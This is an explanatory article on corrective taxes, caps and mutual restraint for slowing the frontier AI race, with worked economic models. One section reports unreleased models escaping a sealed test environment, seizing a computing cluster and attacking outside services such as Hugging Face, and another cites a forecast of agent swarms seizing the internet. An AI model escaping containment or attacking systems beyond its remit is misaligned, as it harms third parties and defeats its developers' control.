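# Taxing frontier AI research to slow a technology race, compared with caps, adaptive limits and mutual restraint

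## The race, the harm to others and the tools for slowing it

A Pigouvian tax is a charge on each unit of an activity, equal to the harm that one more unit does to other people. It is named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the reasoning in 1920, and most discussion of it concerns pollution. It could also apply to frontier AI research, the work that firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do to make the most capable AI systems more capable. Those firms are racing one another, and more than a thousand people who work in the industry have asked for the means to slow the race. Governments could tax the research or limit it directly, or the firms could hold back together.

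### Externalities and the corrective tax

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes Ohio's data-centre corridor, where the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because of rising demand from data centres. When a data centre's owner decides how much computing to run, it considers its own electricity bill but has no commercial reason to consider its neighbours' bills.

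Economists analyse such decisions one unit at a time. A profit-seeking firm keeps adding units of an activity while the benefit of one more (the marginal benefit) exceeds its cost (the marginal cost). Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's first unit of research is worth $10 million to it, the second $9 million, the third $8 million and so on, and that each unit costs $4.5 million. The firm buys six units, because the sixth brings in $5 million and a seventh would bring in only $4 million. If each unit also does $3 million of harm to outsiders, its full cost is $7.5 million, and only the first three units are worth that much. A tax of $3 million per unit makes the firm pay the full cost, so it stops at three units without an official having to set that number.

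Whether the tax is an improvement, and how large a one, depends on whose gains and losses are counted. In the example, the tax cuts the firm's profit from $18 million to $4.5 million, raises $9 million for the treasury and halves the harm from $18 million to $9 million, for a total gain of $4.5 million. A regulator who counted only the harm would see a gain of $9 million and would want no research at all. Every model therefore needs to define regulator welfare, meaning whatever the regulator tries to maximise, and specify whether it includes firms' profits and tax revenue.

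The problem is harder with several firms, because the value to OpenAI of one more unit of research depends on how much Google is doing. Economists then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no firm could gain by changing its own choice alone. Laissez-faire is the outcome when firms choose with no tax, cap or other rule. Even the firms may dislike this outcome. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by pressing on whatever the other does, but both finish worse off than if both had held back. The comparison fits AI only if a firm always does worse by holding back alone, which is an assumption about profits and danger and could be wrong.

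### What frontier research uses, and who bears the risk

Frontier research requires skilled staff and compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Firms use compute to train new models, run experiments and run existing models that help with the work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that published a report on the subject in 2026, divides the labour into software engineering, which includes writing the code for experiments and training runs, and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. AI systems do a growing share of both. As they take over engineers' work, more of a firm's research effort will presumably show up as compute and less as payroll.

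The Institute names several dangers to people outside the firm. New capabilities for cyber or biological attack might arrive before anyone has built defences, developers might lose control of their systems, and a firm far ahead of the rest might gain a troubling amount of power. Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a sealed test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its models, so the attack was a textbook externality.

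The damage was minimal. The case for a large corrective tax rests instead on much bigger disasters that have not occurred, and the Institute concedes that these risks are hard to evaluate from existing evidence. If such a disaster did occur, most of the loss would fall on outsiders, because a firm can lose no more than it owns.

Frontier research also benefits outsiders. The Institute mentions faster economic growth and cures for diseases, and an AI developer will not collect the whole value of a cure. Under Pigou's reasoning, a tax is justified only if the next unit of research does outsiders more harm than good, and a subsidy would be justified if the benefits were greater.

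### Research intensity, technology level and calendar speed

"Slowing AI" can refer to research intensity, the technology level or calendar speed. Research intensity is how much a firm puts into advancing capability per period, for example its share of compute. The technology level is the total capability that all past research has produced. Calendar speed is how much that level rises in a month or a year.

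When research becomes more productive, a firm can advance faster without raising its research intensity. If AI assistance doubles what a firm can discover with a given amount of compute, the firm will advance twice as fast at the same intensity, and a tax that halved its intensity would only bring it back to its old speed.

The difference between speed and level matters just as much for safety, as a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, makes clear. Each of two firms chooses a development speed *a* between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds:

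A(t) = A(0) + ∫₀ᵗ a(s) ds

A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. The hazard does not fall as the firm moves further above the threshold. Even a modest hazard of 2% a year adds up to about an 18% chance of catastrophe over ten years.

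For example, if the leading firm's capability and the threshold both start at zero, the firm races for two years, and *g* is 0.5, then capability reaches 2 and the threshold reaches 1. A prohibitive tax that stopped all research at that point would leave capability at 2, so the hazard would persist for another two years, until the threshold caught up.

This model assumes that safety improves at a pace that does not depend on what the firms do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gives a reason to doubt this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the risks of later models from the weak ones available at the time. If he is right, extra time improves safety more at some technology levels than at others, and a regulator has to consider when the slowdown happens as well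 as how long it lasts.

A tax can apply to any of these quantities. A charge per unit of compute acts on intensity, a charge on training a model beyond some capability score acts on the level, and a charge on each point of improvement within a year acts on speed.

### The tools

A tax fixes the price of research and lets firms decide how much to do at that price. A fixed cap, or quota, limits research intensity or the technology level, and firms cannot pay to exceed it. Under an adaptive cap or tax, the regulator resets the level by a stated rule as it observes progress or as time passes. A risk ceiling limits the chance of catastrophe that a firm may create in a given period and lets the firm choose how to stay under it. Under mutual restraint, rivals hold back voluntarily because each expects the others to race if it does.

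### The call to pace the frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading firms believe they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked only that the US government support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" progress at the leading edge of automated AI development. They did not call for a slowdown itself, or mention a tax or any other specific instrument.

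An early version of the letter's page carried 1,171 signatures. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording. These people know the technology first-hand, but they also have money at stake, and Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the firms already in front. The Institute for Progress objected that the letter gives no specific justification for its claims and that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies.

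More definite proposals soon followed. In August the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, defined pacing as moderating when AI systems above a specified capability level arrive. Its *How to pace the US frontier* offers four rules, ranging from a temporary pause to a ceiling on risk, all of which limit a quantity of some kind.

Amodei wrote in his September essay that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly able to help build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to seize the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do damage possibly in the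 hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. He writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

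At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to work on the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). The difference suggests that a firm will accept a longer wait if its rivals must wait too.

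None of Amodei's steps or principles is a tax. The Institute for Progress comes closest to putting a price on research. It wants government to "incentivize" firms to move resources out of the riskiest automated research once that research crosses a threshold. A tax would create that incentive, but none of the Institute's 23 recommendations is a tax.

### What governments tax now

No government appears to tax frontier AI research specifically. The evidence is best for the United States, where *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options that lawmakers have enacted, proposed or could adopt. They cover data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and general tax reform. None directly taxes the development of more capable models, but several would tax it indirectly. For instance, a tax on computer equipment raises the cost of training runs along with the cost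 of every other use of that equipment.

Current law mostly makes frontier research cheaper. Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. That figure covers all of their business, not only AI, but some of the breaks directly reduce the cost of compute. One is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of new equipment at once. A government that wanted to make frontier research more expensive could start by withdrawing tax breaks like this one.

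The bills before Congress have other aims. Representative Greg Casar would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, and spend the revenue on jobs in fields such as housing construction and child care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Casar said in an interview reposted by TaxProf Blog that the rate would start low and rise if AI caused significant job losses. The tax is therefore adaptive, but it responds to unemployment, so it would stay low however much AI advanced as long as people kept working. Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a one-time tax, payable in stock, to give the public a stake in large AI companies. Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for an AI tax focuses on data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity.

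Senator Ron Wyden's plan shows how far these aims are from Pigou's. It would end investment incentives for data centres and add an excise tax on them, and the Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) say the proposals "will not end data center development". That is a selling point for a tax meant to bring in steady revenue. But a corrective tax works by shrinking the activity it falls on, so a tax on frontier research would fail in its main purpose if the research continued exactly as before, however much money the tax raised.

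Some proposals come closer. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, mention taxes on the computing power used to build or run AI models, and complain that lawmakers are choosing among taxes before settling what the taxes are for. Faivre and Cen count "systemic risks from rapid frontier development" among the costs that AI firms shift onto others. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) describes many proposals outside the United States, most of them prompted by fears for jobs, whose sponsors struggle to define what they would tax.

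A tax has one procedural advantage over a cap in Washington. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax bills by simple majority through the budget reconciliation process, while most other legislation needs enough Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. The advantage is theoretical for now, because the AI tax proposals have come from Democrats and Sanders, and congressional Republicans had been largely quiet on the subject as of September, according to an expert Leddy interviewed for *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*.

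## Why racing firms may go too fast, and how large a corrective tax would be

To set a corrective tax on frontier research, a regulator needs to know how much the pace that suits each firm differs from the pace that would suit everyone. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates part of the answer in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) by comparing firms that each choose their own pace with the same firms under a common rule that sets one pace for all. Gan does not propose a tax, but the results imply one.

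### The racing wedge

Gan models N firms during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each firm chooses a fixed research intensity x, the share of its compute it uses to improve capability. A higher x means an earlier arrival date T, the month when the firm reaches the end of the period.

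Faster research increases the risk of catastrophe. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). When N firms move at the same pace, each firm's research contributes 1/N of H, but a catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all of them.

Speed also pays. Every firm that reaches the end safely has a business worth B, and one firm wins an additional prize worth Π for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ (kappa) measures how strongly the contest rewards arriving early. If κ were zero, the prize would be a lottery. Money that comes later is also worth less, by a discount rate of r per month. Each firm therefore chooses x to maximise its expected payoff, which is

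U = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

where p is its chance of winning the prize. The first factor is the chance that no catastrophe happens, the second is the discount for waiting, and the third is what the firm expects to own at the end.

Gan calls the benefit of going slower the value of a month, V. It is the amount by which the cumulative hazard, H, falls when every firm arrives one month later. A V of 1 percent means the extra month lowers H by 0.01.

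Suppose one firm considers arriving a month later while its rivals carry on as before. The hazard falls by only V/N, because the other firms' research is as dangerous as ever. In return the firm gives up r through discounting. It also gives up κ(N − 1)π/N through worse odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to own, or Π/(Π + NB). The firm accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying by N gives its hurdle:

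V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, every firm arrives a month later. The hazard falls by the whole of V, nobody's odds change, and the only loss is the discounting. The hurdle for the firms as a group is just:

V ≥ r

The racing wedge is the difference between these hurdles, (N − 1)r + κ(N − 1)π. The first term, which Gan calls the hazard externality, exists because one firm's caution mostly protects its rivals. The second term exists because a head start in the contest takes the prize from a rival without making the prize bigger.

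A higher hurdle leads to faster research only if V rises with research intensity, so that a month's delay saves more when firms are going fast. Firms then slow down until V falls to their hurdle, and racing firms stop slowing much sooner than a group would. Gan assumes that V rises with intensity, which is true in the main example but not in every variation.

### The calibration

Gan's main example has three firms, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and a prize that makes up half of the industry's value. Under a common rule, the hurdle equals the discount rate. A racing firm's hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, made up of 0.25 points for discounting, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest, so the outcomes differ widely.

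| Three firms | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Separate choices, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly halts research, cutting it from half of all compute to less than a thousandth. The firms still arrive within six years because Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, so even a tiny share eventually supports a lot of research. The same growth also weakens milder measures. If the firms cut their research share from 50 to 25 percent, they would arrive after 22.1 months instead of 18.

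These inputs are judgments rather than estimates. Gan took the three firms, the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed the 50 percent research share and chose κ so that racing firms would settle on it. The 8.3 percent is therefore how strong the incentive to race would have to be for firms to put half their compute into research when a month's delay would avert that much risk. It doesn't measure how fiercely OpenAI and Google compete. The resulting κ of 0.075 doesn't look extreme, since it means a firm with a one-year lead over two level rivals would win the prize 55 percent of the time.

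The least certain input may be how much a month of waiting improves safety. In the example, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, so V would be negative and neither the racing firms nor the group would want to slow down. Anyone who doubts that time alone makes AI safer, as Amodei did in 2023 when discussing a pause, has the same reason to doubt the size of the wedge.

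The example also fails if the takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months or carries a chance of catastrophe below about 12 percent, because no value of κ then makes 50 percent research an equilibrium. In the low-risk case, the firms would go past 50 percent even if speed had no effect on the prize. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher gives a 5 to 10 percent probability of catastrophe, although the model's figure ought to be higher because it applies only to a takeoff at full speed.

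### How much of the gap is due to the prize

Gan removes the contest from the model to measure its effect. If speed no longer affects the prize but each firm still ignores the danger it poses to its rivals, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 12 percent. That closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, so the prize appears to explain nearly all of it.

The contest explains much less of the gap if Gan removes the hazard externality first. When each firm counts the full hazard from its own research but still competes for the prize, it puts 3.1 percent of its compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe is 33 percent. Removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A firm that counts a third of the danger it creates behaves as if every benefit of speed, including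 the improved odds of winning, were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65 percent of the gap.

The contest's share of the gap changes when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, Gan calculates that the racing hurdle drops from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month. The contest then explains 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if it comes second, an average of 44 percent. The common rule would still cut the chance of catastrophe from 25 to about 4 percent.

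### The implied tax

Gan's conditions are enough to work out a tax, although the derivation below does not appear in Gan's paper. Suppose the government charges each firm a fraction t of its stake for every month by which it arrives earlier, where the stake is the firm's expected payoff U. The charge reduces the private gain from speed, so a firm now stops slowing down when

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N − t

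The regulator wants the firm to stop where the group would, at V = r. Substituting r for V and solving for t gives

t = (N − 1)(r + κπ)/N

With three firms, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the tax is about 2.7 percent of a firm's stake per month of earlier arrival. For a firm with a stake of $1 trillion (an invented figure), the first month would cost $27 billion. A firm that arrived after 18 months instead of 69 would lose about three quarters of its stake to the tax. If the government measures early arrival from month 69, firms that don't arrive before then owe nothing, so a tax that worked perfectly would raise no revenue. With the 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the tax is about 0.5 percent a month.

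The charge must grow with the firm's stake. If a firm arrives 14 months before two rivals that keep to the slow pace, Gan's formulas imply that its expected payoff rises by about 40 percent, mostly because it becomes the favourite to win the prize. A flat monthly fee of 2.7 percent of its original stake would cost it only about 37 percent, so it would pay the fee and race. A charge that compounds on the enlarged stake would remove the whole gain.

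Under Pigou's rule, the regulator must also measure harm at the right pace, which is the one that suits the firms as a group. The 2.7 percent equals the harm a firm does to its rivals when every firm is going slowly. At the racing pace, each month of speed adds far more hazard, and the harm is about 8 percent a month. A regulator who set the tax equal to today's harm would slow the firms too much.

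About 2.5 of the tax's 2.7 points charge the firm for taking the prize from its rivals, and less than 0.2 points charge it for endangering their businesses through a catastrophe. The split arises because Gan's common rule maximises the firms' combined payoff, so regulator welfare here consists of the firms' expected profits. It leaves out the benefit to consumers of getting better AI sooner, and the deaths and losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry. The firms would choose the same 2.7 percent charge for themselves if they could all commit to it, much as members of a cartel might agree on a penalty for overproduction.

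The tax also charges firms for each month they bring arrival forward, which a tax office cannot observe directly. When firms devote half their compute to research, one more percentage point brings arrival forward by 0.11 months. At a research share of 7.7 percent, Gan's formula implies about 0.9 months. A single rate per unit of compute would therefore be too high at one pace or too low at another.

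### Few rivals or many

In Gan's example, a race with more firms is faster and more dangerous, but the tax needed to correct it hardly changes. Two firms would put 11 percent of their compute into research, take 27.7 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five firms would use all the compute the model allows them, finish in 14.6 months and face an 81 percent chance. By the formula above, the corrective tax is 2.4 percent a month for two firms and 2.6 percent for four. It rises so little because a new entrant adds a rival to beat but also makes the prize a smaller part of the industry's total value.

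Gan fixes each firm's safety research at 5 percent of compute, but a tax could also change that share. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms choose between speed and safety as they compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" if AGI arrives. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

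Firms in the model expect to gain from AGI if there are few enough of them. Above a critical number, they expect to lose but race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm that drops out would suffer just as much from a catastrophe as one that stays in, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same conclusion with a different kind of model, which treats each firm's investment as an option it can exercise now or later. It calls the zone in which firms race at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that well-designed private liability could keep firms out of it. Like a tax, liability makes a firm pay for the danger it creates, but liability does so only up to the value of what the firm owns.

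The critical number of firms also determines whether a tax on resources makes AGI safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but that the effect on the risk of doom, given that AGI arrives, reverses at the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety. In that case, a tax that reduced those resources would delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggested limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

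This is a strong reason to tax capability research specifically and exempt safety work, if a tax office can tell them apart. In Gan's model, requiring more safety work is a weak substitute for such a tax. When every firm must put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, firms raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent, while a common rule on research with the same safety share would lower it to 4 percent.

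### Why economists usually favour subsidies

Economists who study research and development (R&D) mostly argue that governments should make it cheaper. Other firms learn from a discovery, and customers pay less for it than it is worth to them. Economists call these benefits to others spillovers, and when they are large, firms do too little research.

Competition can work against this, since some of what a firm earns from a new product comes out of its rivals' sales. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated the two effects by measuring how similar each pair of US firms was in the technologies they patented and, separately, in the markets where they sold. A firm should gain when another firm in its technical field does more research, and lose when a competitor for its customers does. To isolate the effect of research,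 they used changes in R&D caused by changes in state and federal tax incentives. The gains from knowledge spillovers clearly outweighed the losses from stolen business, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm.

Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the work with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. An extra dollar of R&D raised output across the economy by about 58 cents a year, of which the firm that spent the dollar received about 14 cents. They note that the usual case for subsidies would no longer hold if rivalry outweighed the spillovers, a situation they call an "arms race". By their formulas and estimates, business stealing would have had to be more than five times as strong for the private return to exceed the social return.

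An even larger figure comes from Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. They divide the value of all US productivity growth by the cost of all US R&D:

benefit per dollar = (g/r) / (x/y) = (0.018/0.05) / 0.027 = 13.3

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is a yearly discount rate, and x/y is the share of national income that goes to R&D. Each dollar of R&D returns $13.30 on average. The method counts failed projects as well as successful ones, and business stealing cancels out because the total includes both one firm's gain and another's loss. The figure falls to $4.90 if the benefits take 20 years to appear, and to $4 if the economy must also pay for new equipment to use each discovery. Jones and Summers found it hard to get the average return below $4. For an additional dollar, which is what matters for a tax, they calculate a return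 of between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder.

Consumers already gain a good deal from AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked representative samples of US adults how much they would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average was $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025, which implies a total benefit of $172 billion a year after subtracting what people pay. The median answer was only $11.40, so a minority who value chatbots highly account for most of that benefit.

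A tax on frontier research, however, would leave those chatbots available and delay better ones. The total rose by $56 billion a year between the two surveys, so if better models had caused all of the increase, each month of delay would have reduced US consumers' benefit by about $7 billion a year. That figure is probably too high, because part of the increase came from people who had not used chatbots before. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the estimate, reports that users' individual valuations fell slightly between March and July 2026 and that new users drove the growth.

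### When the tax should become a subsidy

Lucking and colleagues measure spillovers and rivalry in decades when no technology caused a catastrophe, and Jones and Summers estimate the returns to innovation from a period of uninterrupted growth. Gan's model includes catastrophe and rivalry but leaves out what firms learn from one another and how customers benefit. To decide between a tax and a subsidy, a regulator has to consider catastrophe, rivalry, spillovers and customer benefits together.

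Gan's V allows a rough version, though Gan does not attempt one. Let D be the loss to people outside the industry if a catastrophe happens, and G their gain from each month of earlier arrival if none does. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a month's delay by every firm lowers it by V × e^(−H) and reduces outsiders' losses by V × D × e^(−H) on average. Outsiders also lose G × e^(−H) on average from the delay, because they would receive G only if there were no catastrophe, which has probability e^(−H). Both amounts contain e^(−H), so only V × D and G need to be compared. If V × D exceeds G at the racing pace, outsiders want the firms to slow down, and the firms would also be better off if they all did. If G is larger, outsiders want the firms to speed up.

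Suppose a catastrophe would cost Americans $100 trillion, an invented figure equal to a little over three years of US output. In Gan's main example, V is 8.3 percent and the chance of escaping catastrophe is 25 percent, so a month's delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 2.1 percentage points and would save Americans about $2.1 trillion on average. In the case where the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent and V is 1.7 percent, the saving would be about $1.3 trillion.

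A thought experiment by Jones and Summers provides a benchmark for G. A country stops all innovation for a year and then resumes where it left off, so every later discovery arrives a year late. The loss is g/r, or 36 percent of a year's income. A one-month stop would cost 3 percent, or about $0.9 trillion for an economy the size of the United States. After allowing for the chance that a catastrophe wipes out the gain, the average cost of a month's delay is about $0.2 trillion in Gan's main example and $0.7 trillion in the 25 percent case. On this benchmark, a delay is worth its cost in both cases, but in the 25 percent case the benefit is only about twice the cost.

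A month of AI takeoff might be worth far more than an ordinary month of innovation. If it were worth ten times as much, G would be $9 trillion. Even with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a month's delay would then cost outsiders about $2.25 trillion on average, slightly more than it saved them, and they would gain from more speed. But $100 trillion is a low estimate of the damage from a disaster that killed much of the population, and a higher D would restore the case for a tax. If safety research achieves nothing, however, no value of D can justify a tax, because V is then negative and delay only prolongs the danger.

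*Report on the Desirability of Science Given New Biotech Risks* makes a similar comparison for biotechnology, between the benefits of faster science and the risk that it helps people create pandemics. The benefits are larger as long as the new dangers add less than 0.2 to 0.5 percent a year to mortality and cannot end civilisation. Domain experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) expected a much smaller increase. If there is also a small chance that science ends civilisation, the answer depends on how much weight one gives to the distant future and on which forecasters one believes, since they disagreed widely about the probability.

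## What a per-unit tax does to research and welfare

Gan's model implies a rate for a corrective tax, but it is too complex to show easily what happens when the rate is wrong. A simpler example with two firms shows this more clearly. The example uses invented numbers and is not a published model.

### Two firms and one tax

Firm i chooses its research intensity xᵢ, and its rival, firm j, chooses xⱼ. Firm i's profit is

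a·xᵢ − b·xⱼ − xᵢ²/2 − t·xᵢ

The firm earns a from each unit of its own research and loses b, for instance through lost customers, from each unit of its rival's. The squared term is the cost of doing research, which rises as the firm moves on to less promising experiments, and t is the tax per unit. Each unit of research by either firm also does net harm h to people outside the industry.

One more unit brings firm i a, and costs it xᵢ in research expenses and t in tax. The firm expands until the two sides are equal, so

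xᵢ = a − t

Under laissez-faire, the tax t is zero and each firm chooses a research level of a. Neither b nor h affects this choice, because firm i cannot control its rival's research and does not pay for the harm.

Suppose regulator welfare is both firms' profits plus tax revenue, minus the harm. The tax then cancels out, since the treasury receives exactly what the firms pay. If both firms choose x, welfare is

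W = 2[(a − b − h)x − x²/2]

Welfare is highest when the amount of research is x = a − b − h, and the firms choose that amount when the tax is t = b + h. With a = 10, b = 4 and h = 3, the best tax is 7.

| Tax per unit | Research per firm | Both firms' profits before tax | Harm to outsiders | Tax revenue | Regulator welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 0 | −40 |
| 3 | 7 | 35 | 42 | 42 | −7 |
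| 4 | 6 | 36 | 36 | 48 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 27 | 18 | 42 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 6 | 18 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to a tax of 10, welfare equals 9 − (7 − t)². The first unit of tax raises it by 13 and the seventh by only 1. At an intensity of 10, a firm's last unit of research brings it almost no benefit and harms everyone else by 7, so the firm loses little by giving it up. A tax of 3.5, half the correct level, therefore achieves three quarters of the possible gain.

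A tax that is too high lowers welfare as much as one that is too low by the same amount, up to the point where research stops. Stopping research is better than laissez-faire here, but only because b + h is more than half of a. If b were 2 and h were 1, the best tax would be 3, any tax above 6 would be worse than none, and stopping research would reduce welfare from 40 under laissez-faire to zero.

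A regulator who charged only for the harm to outsiders would set the tax at 3 and leave welfare at −7. The other 4 covers what each firm takes from its rival, which corresponds to the contest part of Gan's racing wedge. The same is true of patent races, where a firm values the whole prize. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that society gains only from getting the invention sooner than the winner's rivals would have produced it.

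But b could be negative, because it equals lost business minus knowledge spillovers, both of which *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) counts in a firm's profits. If the spillovers were worth 5 more per unit than the lost business, b would be −5 and b + h would be −2. The right policy would then be a subsidy of 2 per unit, even though research still harms outsiders.

### Who gets the revenue

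The tax transfers money from the firms to the government, and it leaves the firms worse off unless the revenue is returned. A tax of 7 cuts each firm's profit from 10 to −7.5. Giving up research would be worse, because the firm would still lose 12 to its rival. If the government sent each firm a fixed payment of 21, which is what the average firm pays in tax, each would make 13.5, more than under laissez-faire. The payment must not depend on the firm's own research, or it would cancel the incentive to slow down.

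The government could instead give the money to the public, as *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) assumes. The paper measures welfare by adding the utility of households to that of an AI developer, so the choice of recipient changes who gains but not total welfare.

That accounting values a dollar equally wherever it ends up. Tax revenue may be worth more than its face value if it allows the government to cut other taxes that discourage work. If each dollar of revenue has an extra value m, the best tax in the example becomes

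t = (b + h + a·m)/(1 + 2m)

With m at 0.3, the tax falls to 6.25. Revenue peaks at a tax of 5, so above that rate a government that wants more money has to cut the tax and allow more research. If the harm were small enough for the original tax to be below 5, the need for money would raise the tax.

A regulator who ignored profits but counted revenue would behave like a monopolist selling permission to do research. It would maximise 2(t − h)(a − t), which gives a tax of 6.5. This is close to 7 only by coincidence, because the tax no longer depends on b and would be 5 even if research harmed nobody. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) also counts revenue as a benefit to the regulator, but allows it a different weight if money matters little compared with the technology's benefits and harms. The regulator in that paper collects revenue through a fixed fee, which can take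 the developer's whole expected gain without changing the return on its next unit of research. The regulator therefore need not distort the pace of research to raise money.

### Spending the revenue on safety

Faivre and Cen would use some AI tax revenue to pay for oversight, including audits and expert staff. The revenue could also fund safety research. Suppose a safety research programme costing 6 reduced the harm per unit from 3 to 1. The best tax would fall to 5, each firm would do 5 units of research instead of 3, and welfare after paying for the programme would be 19, compared with 9 under the tax alone. With the programme but no tax, each firm would still do 10 units and welfare would be −6.

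The safety programme is worth having whichever budget pays for it, and tax revenue is a poor guide to how large it should be. At a tax of 7, revenue is 42 but the remaining harm is 18, so spending all the revenue on safety would waste at least 24.

Safety work can encourage firms to go faster, a drawback the two-firm example leaves out because its firms ignore the harm completely. Firms in Gan's model speed up when a rule requires more safety work. They also speed up when safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. At the original pace, that improvement would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent, but the firms raise the share of compute they devote to research from 50 to 61 percent, which brings the probability back up to 66 percent.

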